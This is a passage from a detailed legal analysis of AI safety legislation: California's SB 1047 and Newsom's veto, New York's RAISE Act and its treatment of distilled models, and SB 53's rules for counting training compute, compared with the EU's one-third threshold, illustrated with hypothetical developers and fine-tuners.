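A also had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as "reasonably possible", that people could trace the actions of the model and its derivatives, and any resulting critical harm, back to those models. The bill did not prescribe a method. The "reasonably possible" qualification is especially important for open weights because someone who can modify a model can presumably also remove many kinds of identifying mark. Until the June amendments, the draft also called for attribution to any user responsible for the harm.

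A's other operational duties covered only the versions it controlled. It had to protect them against theft and unsafe modification, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents affecting them to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

Suppose thieves steal the weights of B's assistant. If B fine-tuned the model through A's API and A hosts the result, A must report the theft. If B downloaded the weights and runs the assistant on its own servers, A has nothing to report. B has nothing to report either, because it is not a developer, so the Attorney General might never hear about the theft.

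A also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and file an annual statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to cover the harms that the original model and its derivatives might reasonably cause. A did not have to file a separate statement for each new derivative.

### When A would have had to pay

The August amendments limited civil penalties for safety violations to cases where the violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximums stayed at 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, but were now based only on the cost of the training compute. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, they would be $20 million and $60 million for A. The Attorney General could also seek damages and an injunction.

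The formula is less clear for F. The maximum first penalty is $4 million if the cost of training F's model means only F's fine-tuning, or $24 million if it also includes A's original training. Mowshowitz considered the restriction to actual or imminent harm a big compromise and found it "rather scary" to leave serious fines until after a disaster.

A developer would not have had to pay for every disaster that involved its model. A harm would have counted only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model or a derivative had caused or materially enabled it. Calvin gave the example of a malicious person who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If that person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not have materially enabled the harm. The *Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the harm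 would have happened anyway.

Calvin's example would rarely help A, since hardly anyone can build a $200 million model from scratch. A could more usefully argue that the attacker could have downloaded another company's model and done the same thing. The wording seems to allow that argument, which would grow stronger as more companies published capable models.

The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The words "ordinary person", added in August, narrowed this exclusion. Calvin explained that harm from a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon would still count, even if an expert could have found all the papers. A separate exclusion concerned products that joined a covered model to other programs or models. Harm from such a product would not have counted if the covered model had added nothing material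 to the other software's power to cause it.

### The ban on shifting liability by contract

CalChamber had wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm. The final text would have prevented developers from getting the same result through their terms of use. It would have voided any contract term that sought to waive liability for violating the bill, to obstruct enforcement of that liability, or to shift it to someone in exchange for access to the developer's products or services.

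The bill mentioned contracts of adhesion, the take-it-or-leave-it terms that people accept when they download a model or open an API account. A could not, for example, publish its weights under a licence that required every user to pay A's penalties if a modified version caused a catastrophe. Without this rule, A could have used standard terms to shift tens of millions of dollars in liability onto companies like B, which had no duties under the bill and might never have read the clause.

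The ban covered only liability under the bill. A and B could still agree on who would pay for a wrong diagnosis or a leak of patient records. A could also forbid B to remove the model's safeguards and cut off B's access if it did. The wording also does not appear to rule out insurance, since an insurer takes on risk in return for a premium, not for the use of A's model.

The committee had removed A's earlier duty to impose "reasonable requirements" on companies that built derivatives. Under the final text, A could have set its own conditions for B but would still have been liable for its own violations, whatever B had agreed to.

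### The veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe to act, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He mainly objected to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate.

Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large systems.

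Newsom did not mention fine-tuning, distillation or derivatives, and he gave no example of a dangerous small model. His argument is weakest for a version like B's hospital assistant, which is specialised but as large as the model it came from. A also had to account for such modifications in its tests.

He has a stronger case with a model trained from scratch on biological data using a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP. Its developer would have had no duties under the bill, however dangerous the model turned out to be. Company C would also have had no duties. Its student is not a derivative because it is not a copy of A's model, and C has not fine-tuned a covered model in the bill's sense because it has not adjusted the weights of one. A's protocol would have had to address the use of A's model to create another covered model, but C's student is far too small to be one.

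SB 1047 required the Government Operations Agency to update the computing thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, which partly answers Newsom's complaint that regulation must keep pace with the technology. But the agency could not change the dollar amounts, so the bill would not have covered a new model that cost less than $100 million to train, however low the agency set the computing threshold. The Assembly committee had acknowledged in June that changing this figure might require new legislation.

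Newsom's two objections also lead to different laws. The state should regulate more models if small ones can be as dangerous as large ones, but it should regulate how people use models if the danger depends on the setting. Rules about use would suit B's assistant, which helps with medical decisions in a place that inspectors can visit. They would do much less about someone who runs C's student on a private computer to plan an attack. In his reply to the veto, Mowshowitz similarly argued that developers have to make the systems themselves safe, because a state that lets companies build unsafe systems has no way to enforce restrictions on their users.

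Senator Scott Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom had written that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". He promised to work with the Legislature to find such an approach.

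## New York's 2025 RAISE Act and distilled models

SB 1047 would have placed no duties on Company C, no matter how capable the student model it trained on A's answers was. New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores tried to cover such models in the RAISE Act, which they introduced in March 2025. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, which a supporter posted online the day the bill was introduced, called its treatment of distillation the biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of SB 1047.

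The version that lawmakers passed in June and Governor Hochul signed in December, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), does not use the word "derivative". It defines two kinds of frontier model. The Act gives them no names, but "full-scale" and "distilled" describe them well enough:

- A full-scale model is one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
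- A distilled model is one produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to a full-scale model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

The duties applied to a "large developer", meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and spent a total of more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". It had to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a later one, without having to show that anyone had been hurt.

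This text nominally took effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it and about a week before she signed the amendment that replaced it. The amendment removed the distillation clause, as part of what the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes as harmonisation with California's rules.

### DeepSeek and the reason for the clause

In May 2025, Bores said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (episode *The RAISE Act*) that the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek". He told the host, Nathan Labenz, that without the clause the law would cover only individual models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, and would miss anything like DeepSeek. He did not want a law that applied to the "first movers" while companies that copied them, especially overseas, introduced similar risks.

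He conceded that the clause would not have covered the DeepSeek model that had caused the alarm. He said DeepSeek trained it on the outputs of OpenAI's o1, which could not count as a teacher because it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, claimed "substantial evidence" for this, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

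Gounardes seems to have left Bores to explain distillation. *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) described a law for companies that had spent over $100 million on training advanced models, and did not mention distillation or DeepSeek. Bores also left distillation out of some of his shorter descriptions. In TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), he said the Act applied only to those spending more than $100 million on a model's final training run.

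The general case for the clause does not depend on DeepSeek. LawAI, a legal research group, told California's working group on frontier models that techniques such as distillation might justify covering models below a compute threshold.

The clause probably would not have done what Bores wanted, though. He told Labenz that a "DeepSeek like thing in the future" would have to meet all the Act's requirements if it was available in New York. But he also insisted that the $100 million total was a separate threshold and that the bill did not apply to anyone below it. Labenz recalled that DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million on its V3 model. At that price, a company that made only distilled models would have had to train 17 of them before the bill applied to it. A company that causes alarm because it trains models so cheaply is unlikely to reach $100 million soon unless it also trains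 full-scale models.

The clause fits the largest American developers much better. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) notes that developers often use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their flagship models, and gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples. Those companies had already spent enough to be large developers, so the clause would have required them to test and document these smaller models too.

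### How the $5 million test moved

As introduced in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) treated every distillation of a full-scale model as a frontier model, even if the distillation cost $50. The $5 million figure was in the definition of a large developer, which required a company to have trained at least one frontier model that cost more than $5 million and to have spent more than $100 million on frontier models in total.

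The $5 million test for developers had almost no effect. Anyone who had trained a full-scale model had spent at least twenty times that amount on it. The test could have exempted only a company that had reached $100 million in spending by making more than twenty distilled models that each cost $5 million or less.

Moving the figure into the definition of a frontier model gave it some effect. Suppose an engineer at Company A spends $500 distilling A's model into a small one that does a single task nearly as well. If the small model counted as having similar capabilities, A needed a published safety protocol covering it before release under the March text, but not under the June text. The change therefore helped large developers release small distilled models. It made no difference to start-ups that had spent less than $100 million, because neither version covered them.

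Bores already described the $5 million floor as part of the definition of a frontier model in his interview with Labenz, when the bill still required the outside audits that lawmakers later dropped. The amendment may just have made the text match what he had meant.

The June text also changed how a developer calculates compute cost. In March this was the cost of the computing "used in training a model", and in June it became the cost of the "final training run", at published cloud prices. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill, calls the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope". It is generous, since a developer can leave out its experiments and abandoned attempts, but it is less clear for a model trained in stages. If "final training run" meant only the last stage, A could count the $2 million it spent on fine-tuning and ignore the $200 million spent before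 that, and the Act would cover hardly any models. A court would surely take the phrase to mean the whole run that produced the finished model.

C's final run is the training of the student. The cost of that run does not clearly include generating A's answers, and it excludes training any earlier students that C discarded. If C starts from a downloaded model, the cost of training that model probably does not count either, because someone else paid for it in an earlier run.

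This makes $5 million a high floor. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, it buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 70-billion-weight student took at most about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or $30,000. A student of that size would have to train on about 12 trillion tokens to reach the floor, close to the 13 trillion reported for GPT-4 in a leak. The clause therefore covered students that a company trained on an enormous scale, but not those made with the short, cheap fine-tuning that DeepSeek used.

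### What counts as distillation

The Act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". In supervised learning, a model trains on examples paired with the desired answers. C does this when it trains a student model on A's answers.

The definition's reference to output matters because distillation has changed. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate Judiciary Committee that one common use of distillation today is to create synthetic training data. This differs somewhat from the method Google researchers developed in 2015 for image and speech recognition, but the New York definition covers both.

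It does not seem to cover reinforcement learning. If C's student attempts a million tasks and A's model only scores the attempts, the student may learn a great deal from A's model without being given any answers to imitate. If a company started with A's answers and finished with A's scores, the student would be a product of distillation, but the Act did not explain whether the scoring stage counted towards the $5 million.

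The requirement that the teacher be larger excluded a student of the same size, even one that learned everything from A's model. The Act did not specify how to measure size. The number of weights is the obvious measure, but developers of closed models often keep it secret, so C might not know whether its student was smaller, or whether its teacher was a full-scale model. California's drafters had faced a similar problem in June 2024, when they required A to give other companies enough information to apply the 25 percent rule. New York's Act had no such requirement, though if A had published a safety protocol for the model, C could fairly safely conclude that it was full-scale.

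"Similar or equivalent capabilities" is the vaguest part of the definition. Bores told Labenz that the student should perform similarly to the original and be "as broad". On his reading, a student that only answers questions about electricity bills is not a frontier model, whatever it cost. Neither is a student that C trains only on virology, although it could be as dangerous as its teacher in that field. Newsom had warned about small, specialised models like this in his veto message.

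The Act also set no minimum for how much of the student's training had to come from the teacher. If 2 percent of a company's training text consists of A's answers, it is hard to tell whether the company produced its model by "applying" distillation or just used some synthetic data. The company would have good reason to argue that it just used synthetic data.

### Three distillations

Suppose Company G is a laboratory that has already spent $300 million on full-scale models, while C is a start-up that has never trained a frontier model. Each spends $6 million distilling A's model into a student with similar abilities. G then spends another $6 million distilling its student into an even smaller model.

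| Distillation | Is the student a frontier model? | Is the company a large developer? | Did the Act's duties apply to the student? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G distils A's model | Yes | Yes, it has spent $306 million | Yes |
| C distils A's model | Yes | No, it has spent $6 million | No |
| G distils its own student | No | Yes | No |

Before releasing its first student, G has to write a protocol for it, test the student and publish the protocol. A first violation could cost G up to $10 million, more than it spent training the student.

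C has made a frontier model but has no duties under the Act for it. The student's status as a frontier model could still affect A, whose protocol had to describe how it tested whether someone could use its model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. A therefore had to consider C's student. If C had spent only $4 million, the student would not have been a frontier model, and A would not have had to consider it unless making it was a misuse of A's model.

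The Act does not cover G's second student because the teacher in a distillation had to be a full-scale model, and G's first student is itself distilled. The drafters may have wanted to avoid covering a chain of ever smaller models. But the rule depends on the number of distillation steps, regardless of what the model can do, so if little ability is lost at each step, G can release a nearly equivalent model without any of the Act's duties.

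G might also try having a new subsidiary do the first distillation, since a subsidiary that has spent only $6 million looks like C. The March text let courts disregard corporate structures set up to avoid liability, but the June text did not. The Attorney General would have had to rely instead on the definition of "person", which still included a group of persons "acting in concert".

### The claim about start-ups

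Several critics claimed that C would owe the full duties. The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the bill on behalf of open-source developers, wrote that the Act imposed obligations on developers who spent more than $5 million on a frontier model or a model distilled from one. The lawyer John Eden, in *New York's RAISE Act*, described a "knowledge distillation trap", giving the example of a start-up with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation and then has to maintain safety protocols, annual reviews and an incident reporting system.

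This is wrong because the $5 million test only decides whether a model is a frontier model. Every duty in the Act fell on large developers, and Eden's start-up is $95 million short of being one. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's summary of the bill, sets out both tests correctly.

The critics overlooked the test of total spending, whose only real purpose was to protect companies like C. A company that has trained a full-scale model has necessarily spent more than $100 million on it, so the test could exempt only companies whose frontier models were all distilled.

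The law was confusing to describe when Eden wrote in January 2026, because Hochul had signed the June text but had agreed with legislators to change it, and the new wording was not yet public. The law firm Jones Walker explained that the signed statute used compute costs, which an amendment would replace with a test of $500 million in annual revenue. Eden combined the agreed revenue test with the old distillation clause. His example fails under that version too, because a start-up "nowhere near the $500 million revenue mark" would not be a large developer.

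Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who called some of the bill's key definitions overly broad or unclear, and the bill "a real risk to smaller companies". The definition of distillation is unclear, but that would have mattered mainly to companies that had already spent around $100 million, since smaller companies had no obligations under the bill however a court read the definition.

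The AI Alliance had a better argument about A. It objected that an open-source developer would have to assess and mitigate every risk of every smaller model distilled from its own, which it called "clearly an impossibility". The Act required less, because A had to test for the creation of other frontier models, not of every student. Still, A could not know in advance who would distil its model or what they would do with the result. Labenz raised a similar worry about published weights with Bores, who replied that the bill was neutral between open and closed models. Bores argued that almost everyone thinks some capabilities are too dangerous to publish, and that the bill required developers to decide where to draw the line and keep to it.

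### Fine-tuning

The Act had no rule for fine-tuning. Bores told Labenz that the distillation clause did not cover "post training modification". The definition supports his reading, because a fine-tuned copy of A's model is the same size as the original.

Company B therefore had no duties under the RAISE Act for its hospital assistant. Company F had none for its $40 million fine-tune either, because it had spent too little to be a large developer, whether or not its version was a frontier model. SB 1047 would have treated the fine-tune as a new covered model.

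The result is stranger if G does the same fine-tuning, because G is a large developer. Even if A's operations count towards the 10^26 threshold, the most natural reading is that the compute cost of the final training run is the $40 million G spent, which is below $100 million. G would then owe the full duties for a $6 million student of A's model but none for a $40 million fine-tune of it, although the fine-tune is larger and probably more capable.

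A kept some responsibility, because its protocol had to describe how it tested whether someone could modify its model, or run it with more computing power, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This duty applied however little the modification cost, so it covered B's fine-tune as well as F's. A also had to consider combinations with other software.

### Buying a frontier model

A start-up that spent nothing on training could have become a large developer by buying a frontier model. If the seller transferred "full intellectual property rights" in the model and kept none, the buyer counted as the large developer and took on the duties.

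The rule makes sense for an ordinary sale. If A sells its model outright to Company H, H controls the weights and decides who can use them, and A can no longer test or withdraw the model. A would still be a large developer for any other frontier models it had trained.

To pass its duties to a buyer, A had to give up all its rights in the model, including the right to resell it. If A sold the model but kept the right to use it in its own products, A remained responsible. Publishing the weights did not pass A's duties to the public, because a company that downloads open weights gets only a licence. A customer who rents access through an API gets even fewer rights.

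Read literally, the rule would also have applied if C sold its $6 million student to another start-up. Because the sentence begins with "a person", not "a large developer", the buyer would have owed full duties that C had never had. This is very unlikely to have been the intention, since the sentence is part of the definition of a large developer and reads more naturally as moving an existing responsibility than as creating a new one.

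### Harm done by someone else

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime with "no meaningful human intervention".

Often another person would stand between the developer and the harm. Suppose someone downloads A's model, removes its refusals and uses it to help make a biological weapon. The March text would have attributed the harm to A if A's activities had made it "substantially easier or more likely". The June text replaced this with three conditions, and A was responsible only if all of them were met:

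- A's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm.
- The attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of what A did.
- A could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

The second condition would have helped A most. Any developer that publishes weights can foresee that somebody will remove the safeguards, but it is much harder to show that a mass killing is a probable consequence of publication, when nearly everyone who downloads the model will use it harmlessly. A might also dispute the third condition by arguing that no safeguard survives once the weights are public. The Attorney General could answer that A could have kept the weights private, but a court would have to decide whether that counts as a security measure.

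These conditions affected A's duties before any attack took place. The ban on deployment and the duty to install safeguards both depended on the risk of critical harm, so a narrower definition of that harm reduced what A had to guard against. If an attack by a stranger was possible but not probable, A could argue that it didn't have to consider that attack when deciding whether to release the model.

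Two other changes in the June text helped A. The March text, like SB 1047, would have voided contract terms that shifted liability under the Act to a developer's customers. The June text dropped this provision, so the Act itself did not stop A from publishing its weights under a licence that required B to reimburse A's penalties. The June text also added a sentence confirming that a large developer could argue that someone else was responsible for a harm or violation.

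The AI Alliance thought the duty to report incidents was unworkable for open models because a developer would have to monitor how other people used them. But the Act did not require developers to monitor downloaded copies, and the 72-hour reporting period began only when the developer learned of an incident or of facts that gave it reason to believe one had occurred. According to *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, by Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, Hochul noted in her approval memo that large developers may describe the limits of their knowledge about incidents involving models that unaffiliated third parties have modified. She evidently expected a developer to report an incident with someone else's modified version of its model if it heard about one, even though the Act had no category for modified models.

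## SB 53 and the question of whose computing power counts

California's SB 53 has a rule that mentions fine-tuning but none for distillation, the opposite of New York's 2025 text. Senator Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Senate gave final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September.

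The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) drops SB 1047's covered model derivatives, its fine-tuning thresholds and its tests based on training cost. It replaces them with a single sentence on how to add up a model's training compute. That sentence is clear when one company does all the training, but much less so when another company fine-tunes the model.

### The counting rule

SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes the original training run. It also includes later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and any other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

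The rule prevents a company from staying below the threshold by dividing its own training into stages. Suppose company A pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold, but together they come to 1.2 × 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. The same applies if A trains an old model further a year later. California counts all of this compute, at least when the same company does the work, whereas Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, and Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to count fine-tuning once it passed 15 percent of the original compute.

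SB 53 places its duties on a "frontier developer," which it defines separately as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to meet the threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

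Large frontier developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and they must comply with it. They must summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large frontier developers.

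### Two readings

When B downloads and fine-tunes A's model, B's operations count towards B's total. The dispute is over whether A's operations count as well.

The case for counting A's training compute toward B's total rests on the rule for adding up compute, under which the total "shall include computing for the original training run". The rule does not specify who must have carried out that run, and it refers to modifications of a "preceding" foundation model, which could easily be someone else's. If B fine-tunes A's model, B is the developer that applies the modification, so B's total would be the whole of A's training run plus B's fine-tuning. On this reading, anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer, however little computing they use.

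The case against counting A's computing power toward B's total rests on the definition of a frontier developer, which refers to the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". A, not B, used the computing power for the original operations. If B inherited A's total, the words "has used" would be almost redundant, because everyone who had trained a frontier model would meet that part of the test. "Intends to use" would still have a purpose, since it covers a company that has started a very large training run but not finished it.

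The two definitions need not conflict, because one defines a kind of model and the other a kind of developer. B's version can be a frontier model because more than 10^26 operations went into producing its weights. B performed only a small share of those operations, so it is not a frontier developer. This interpretation is probably the best one because it gives each definition its natural meaning.

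The bill's history supports this reading. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier analysis for a hearing on 16 July, shows that the counting rule was then part of the definition of a "large developer", the only kind of company the bill regulated at the time. A large developer was a person who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the original run and any later modifications "to a preceding foundation model". That version did not mention modifications "the developer applies" or how much computing power the person had used.

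PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025) dates the last amendment to 5 September. By then the drafters had moved the counting rule into the definition of a frontier model, added "the developer applies" to it, and written a separate test of the person's own use of computing power. The last two changes tie the count more closely to a particular company's work, which would be odd if the drafters wanted operations performed by A to count toward B's total.

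Lawmakers may have included the words "the developer applies" mainly to protect A. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations told the committee that an initial developer should not count as the developer of a model that someone else later modified. Without those three words, a company whose model was just below the threshold might have become a frontier developer because someone else downloaded the model and trained it further. The September analysis does not explain the change and says only that lawmakers narrowed and refined "various definitions".

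Two further points count against adding A's total to B's. Unlike the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, SB 53 does not require A to disclose its training compute, so B might have no way to calculate the sum. The Legislature also declared that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and B is usually such a company.

Suppose, however, that B belongs to a hospital chain with $2 billion in annual revenue. If B inherited A's total, the chain's revenue would make B a large frontier developer. B would then have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services because it had adapted a downloaded model to read medical records. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post published shortly before the final vote, cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024. Any of them could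 be in the same position after fine-tuning a model. A start-up would have only the basic duties and, according to the committee, would face no civil penalty for neglecting them.

### Two fine-tunes

Two cases in which A's model differs in size show how much depends on the reading. In the first, A trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and B fine-tunes it with 10^24. In the second, A's model takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, and B adds 2 × 10^25.

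| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| A's operations | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 |
| B's operations | 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Total | 3.01 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Is A a frontier developer? | Yes | No |
| Is B, if it inherits A's total? | Yes | Yes |
| Is B, if only its own operations count? | No | No |

In the first case, B has used one hundredth of the threshold amount of computing power. Treating B as a frontier developer would produce a second transparency report about a model that A has already described. The state would learn what B's version is for, and B would also have to report incidents. Even if A's computing power does not count toward B's total, A still has all its duties for the original model.

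The second case is more troubling because the finished model took more than 10^26 operations, but neither company performed that many. Under the interpretation that best fits the law's text, it is a frontier model with no frontier developer. Unless B inherits A's total, nobody has to publish a report about the model or tell the state about an incident involving it.

Inheritance would fill that gap, but it would require B to add A's computing power to its own, which B may be unable to do. A has no duties in the second case, so it has published no transparency report from which B might learn how close A's model was to the threshold. B could estimate A's computing power from the number of weights and the amount of training data if A had published both.

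Even the broad reading would miss some models, because "the developer applies" excludes computing power used by companies in between. Suppose A trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a second company fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25, and a third adds 2 × 10^25. The total is again 1.1 × 10^26. But unless a court treats the second company's work as part of the original run, the third company would count only the original run and its own modifications, which come to 8 × 10^25.

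When B fine-tunes a model through A's API, B chooses the data and gives the instructions, but A's computers perform the operations, so either company might be the one that "applies" the modification. If A does, it could become a frontier developer because it carried out a customer's order.

A company might also create the second case on purpose by having one subsidiary pre-train a model and another finish it. SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliated companies but has no similar rule for their computing power. SB 1047 defined "person" to include a group acting in concert, but SB 53's definitions do not include the term. A court might still treat the two subsidiaries as one developer if they were carrying out a single plan, but it would have less statutory text to rely on.

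### The European one-third rule

The European Commission addressed the same question in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the original's training compute. "Provider" is the EU AI Act's term for the company responsible for a model.

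B would not become a provider in either case. Its fine-tuning used about 0.3 percent as much compute as A in the first case and 22 percent in the second, where B would have needed more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider. Company F, which fine-tuned a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP using a fifth as much compute, would also be below the European limit, although it was above SB 1047's.

The two systems still give different results in the second case, because the EU has a lower threshold for the original model. The AI Act's stricter rules for systemic risk apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and A used nine times that much. A must therefore assess the model's risks in the EU even if B has no duties there. In California, A used too little compute to have any duties, so exempting B leaves neither company with them.

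Because Europe's threshold is one third of the original model's compute, it rises as models grow. If California counts only a modifier's own operations, a modifier there must use more than 10^26 FLOP to be covered, whatever the size of the original model. Europe's threshold is lower than that until the original model's compute reaches 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and higher afterwards. On that reading, a company that used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to modify a model trained with 6 × 10^26 FLOP would be a frontier developer in California but not a provider in Europe, because it used only a quarter of the original compute.

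A one-third threshold better reflects the idea that whoever did a large share of the work should be responsible for the result. But like California's abandoned 25 percent rule, it depends on B knowing A's computing total. A test based on B's own operations is much easier to apply, because B knows how much computing it bought and its cloud provider can confirm the figure.

### What commentators made of the text

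*More on SB 53* states the narrow reading most firmly. It argues that the bill regulates a developer only if "that person (not someone else)" has used the necessary computing power, so companies that fine-tune or otherwise adapt someone else's model have no obligations. It predicts that large companies will license and customise a model because that is far cheaper than training their own.

In a comment under the post, a reader challenged this by quoting the counting rule and asking why a fine-tuner's total would not include the original training run. The post's answer comes from the definition of a frontier developer, which the reader did not discuss. The question is still fair, because the post had not discussed the counting rule.

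Most of the legal summaries do not choose between the readings. The law firm Orrick writes in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the threshold includes later modifications "applied to the model", a paraphrase that leaves out who applies them. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly refers to "cumulative compute" from initial training and later fine-tuning without saying whose. Both descriptions are accurate for companies that do all their own training, as do the companies the law was mainly written for.

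JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, goes a little further by advising organisations to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and to estimate the cumulative compute. This is sensible for a cautious company, and it would be necessary if B inherited A's total. However, the advice does not show that B inherits it, because a company can list all its models and still have no duties for most of them.

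The Assembly committee came closer to the narrow reading. Its September analysis describes a frontier developer as someone who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to" the necessary level of computing power. A small company like B has no such access. A large cloud company, however, has access to far more than 10^26 operations, even if it uses only 10^24 to fine-tune A's model. The statutory test is what the person has used or intends to use, not what it can access, so this company would be outside the definition unless it had also trained a frontier model of its own. The analysis elsewhere wrongly describes 10^26 FLOP as a number of operations per second, which is a speed rather than a total, so its paraphrases deserve limited weight.

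### When the modifier is already a frontier developer

The difference between models and people also affects Company G, which has trained its own frontier models. Suppose G downloads A's 2 × 10^26 FLOP model, fine-tunes it with 10^24 FLOP and offers the result to customers. G is already a frontier developer because of its earlier work. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This wording does not expressly limit the duty to modified versions of the developer's own models.

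On a literal reading, this requires G to publish a report if it substantially changes A's model, though B could make the same changes without having to publish one. The JD Supra guide suggests a narrower approach by referring to an entity that qualifies as a frontier developer "for a model", which would mean checking G's computing power separately for each model. The definition does tie the computing power to a particular model, but once a person has met the test, the statute does not limit the term "frontier developer" to that person's work on that model.

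The literal result is defensible because G already has staff and procedures for assessing frontier models. It would also be strange if G could offer a powerful new product without a report just because a competitor did the pre-training.

The counting rule treats C's student differently because distillation does not modify the teacher. C trains new weights on A's answers, and nothing in the rule adds A's training operations to C's total. If C starts from a smaller downloaded model, that model is the "preceding foundation model", and the rule might count the operations used to train it, but would still exclude those used to train the teacher. SB 53 does not say whether to count the computing used to generate the answers.

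### New reports for A's own modified versions

After its first report, SB 53 requires A to report again when it deploys a substantially modified version of the model, but the law does not define "substantially". A developer may update a model many times after release, with changes ranging from minor adjustments to significant new abilities.

A large frontier developer first decides for itself whether a modified model needs a new report. Its framework must describe how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to require one. The rule A adopts might be based on extra training compute, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, or any change to the model's safeguards. The statute sets no minimum, so A could choose a demanding or lax standard.

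A would have to publish whichever standard it chose and then comply with it. If its framework promised a new report whenever a model improved by a certain amount on a test of biological knowledge, A could face a penalty for failing to publish one. This gives A a reason to write the standard vaguely. Outsiders can compare A's standard with those of its competitors, which may discourage A from writing one that no update would ever trigger.

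A's own standard may not decide whether a modification is substantial. The duty to publish a report for a substantially modified version is in a different subdivision from the duty to explain the standard, and its text does not make the developer's opinion conclusive. If A removed its model's refusals and released the new version without a report, the Attorney General could argue that this was a substantial modification regardless of A's standard. A court would probably give some weight to a reasonable standard that A had published in advance and followed consistently.

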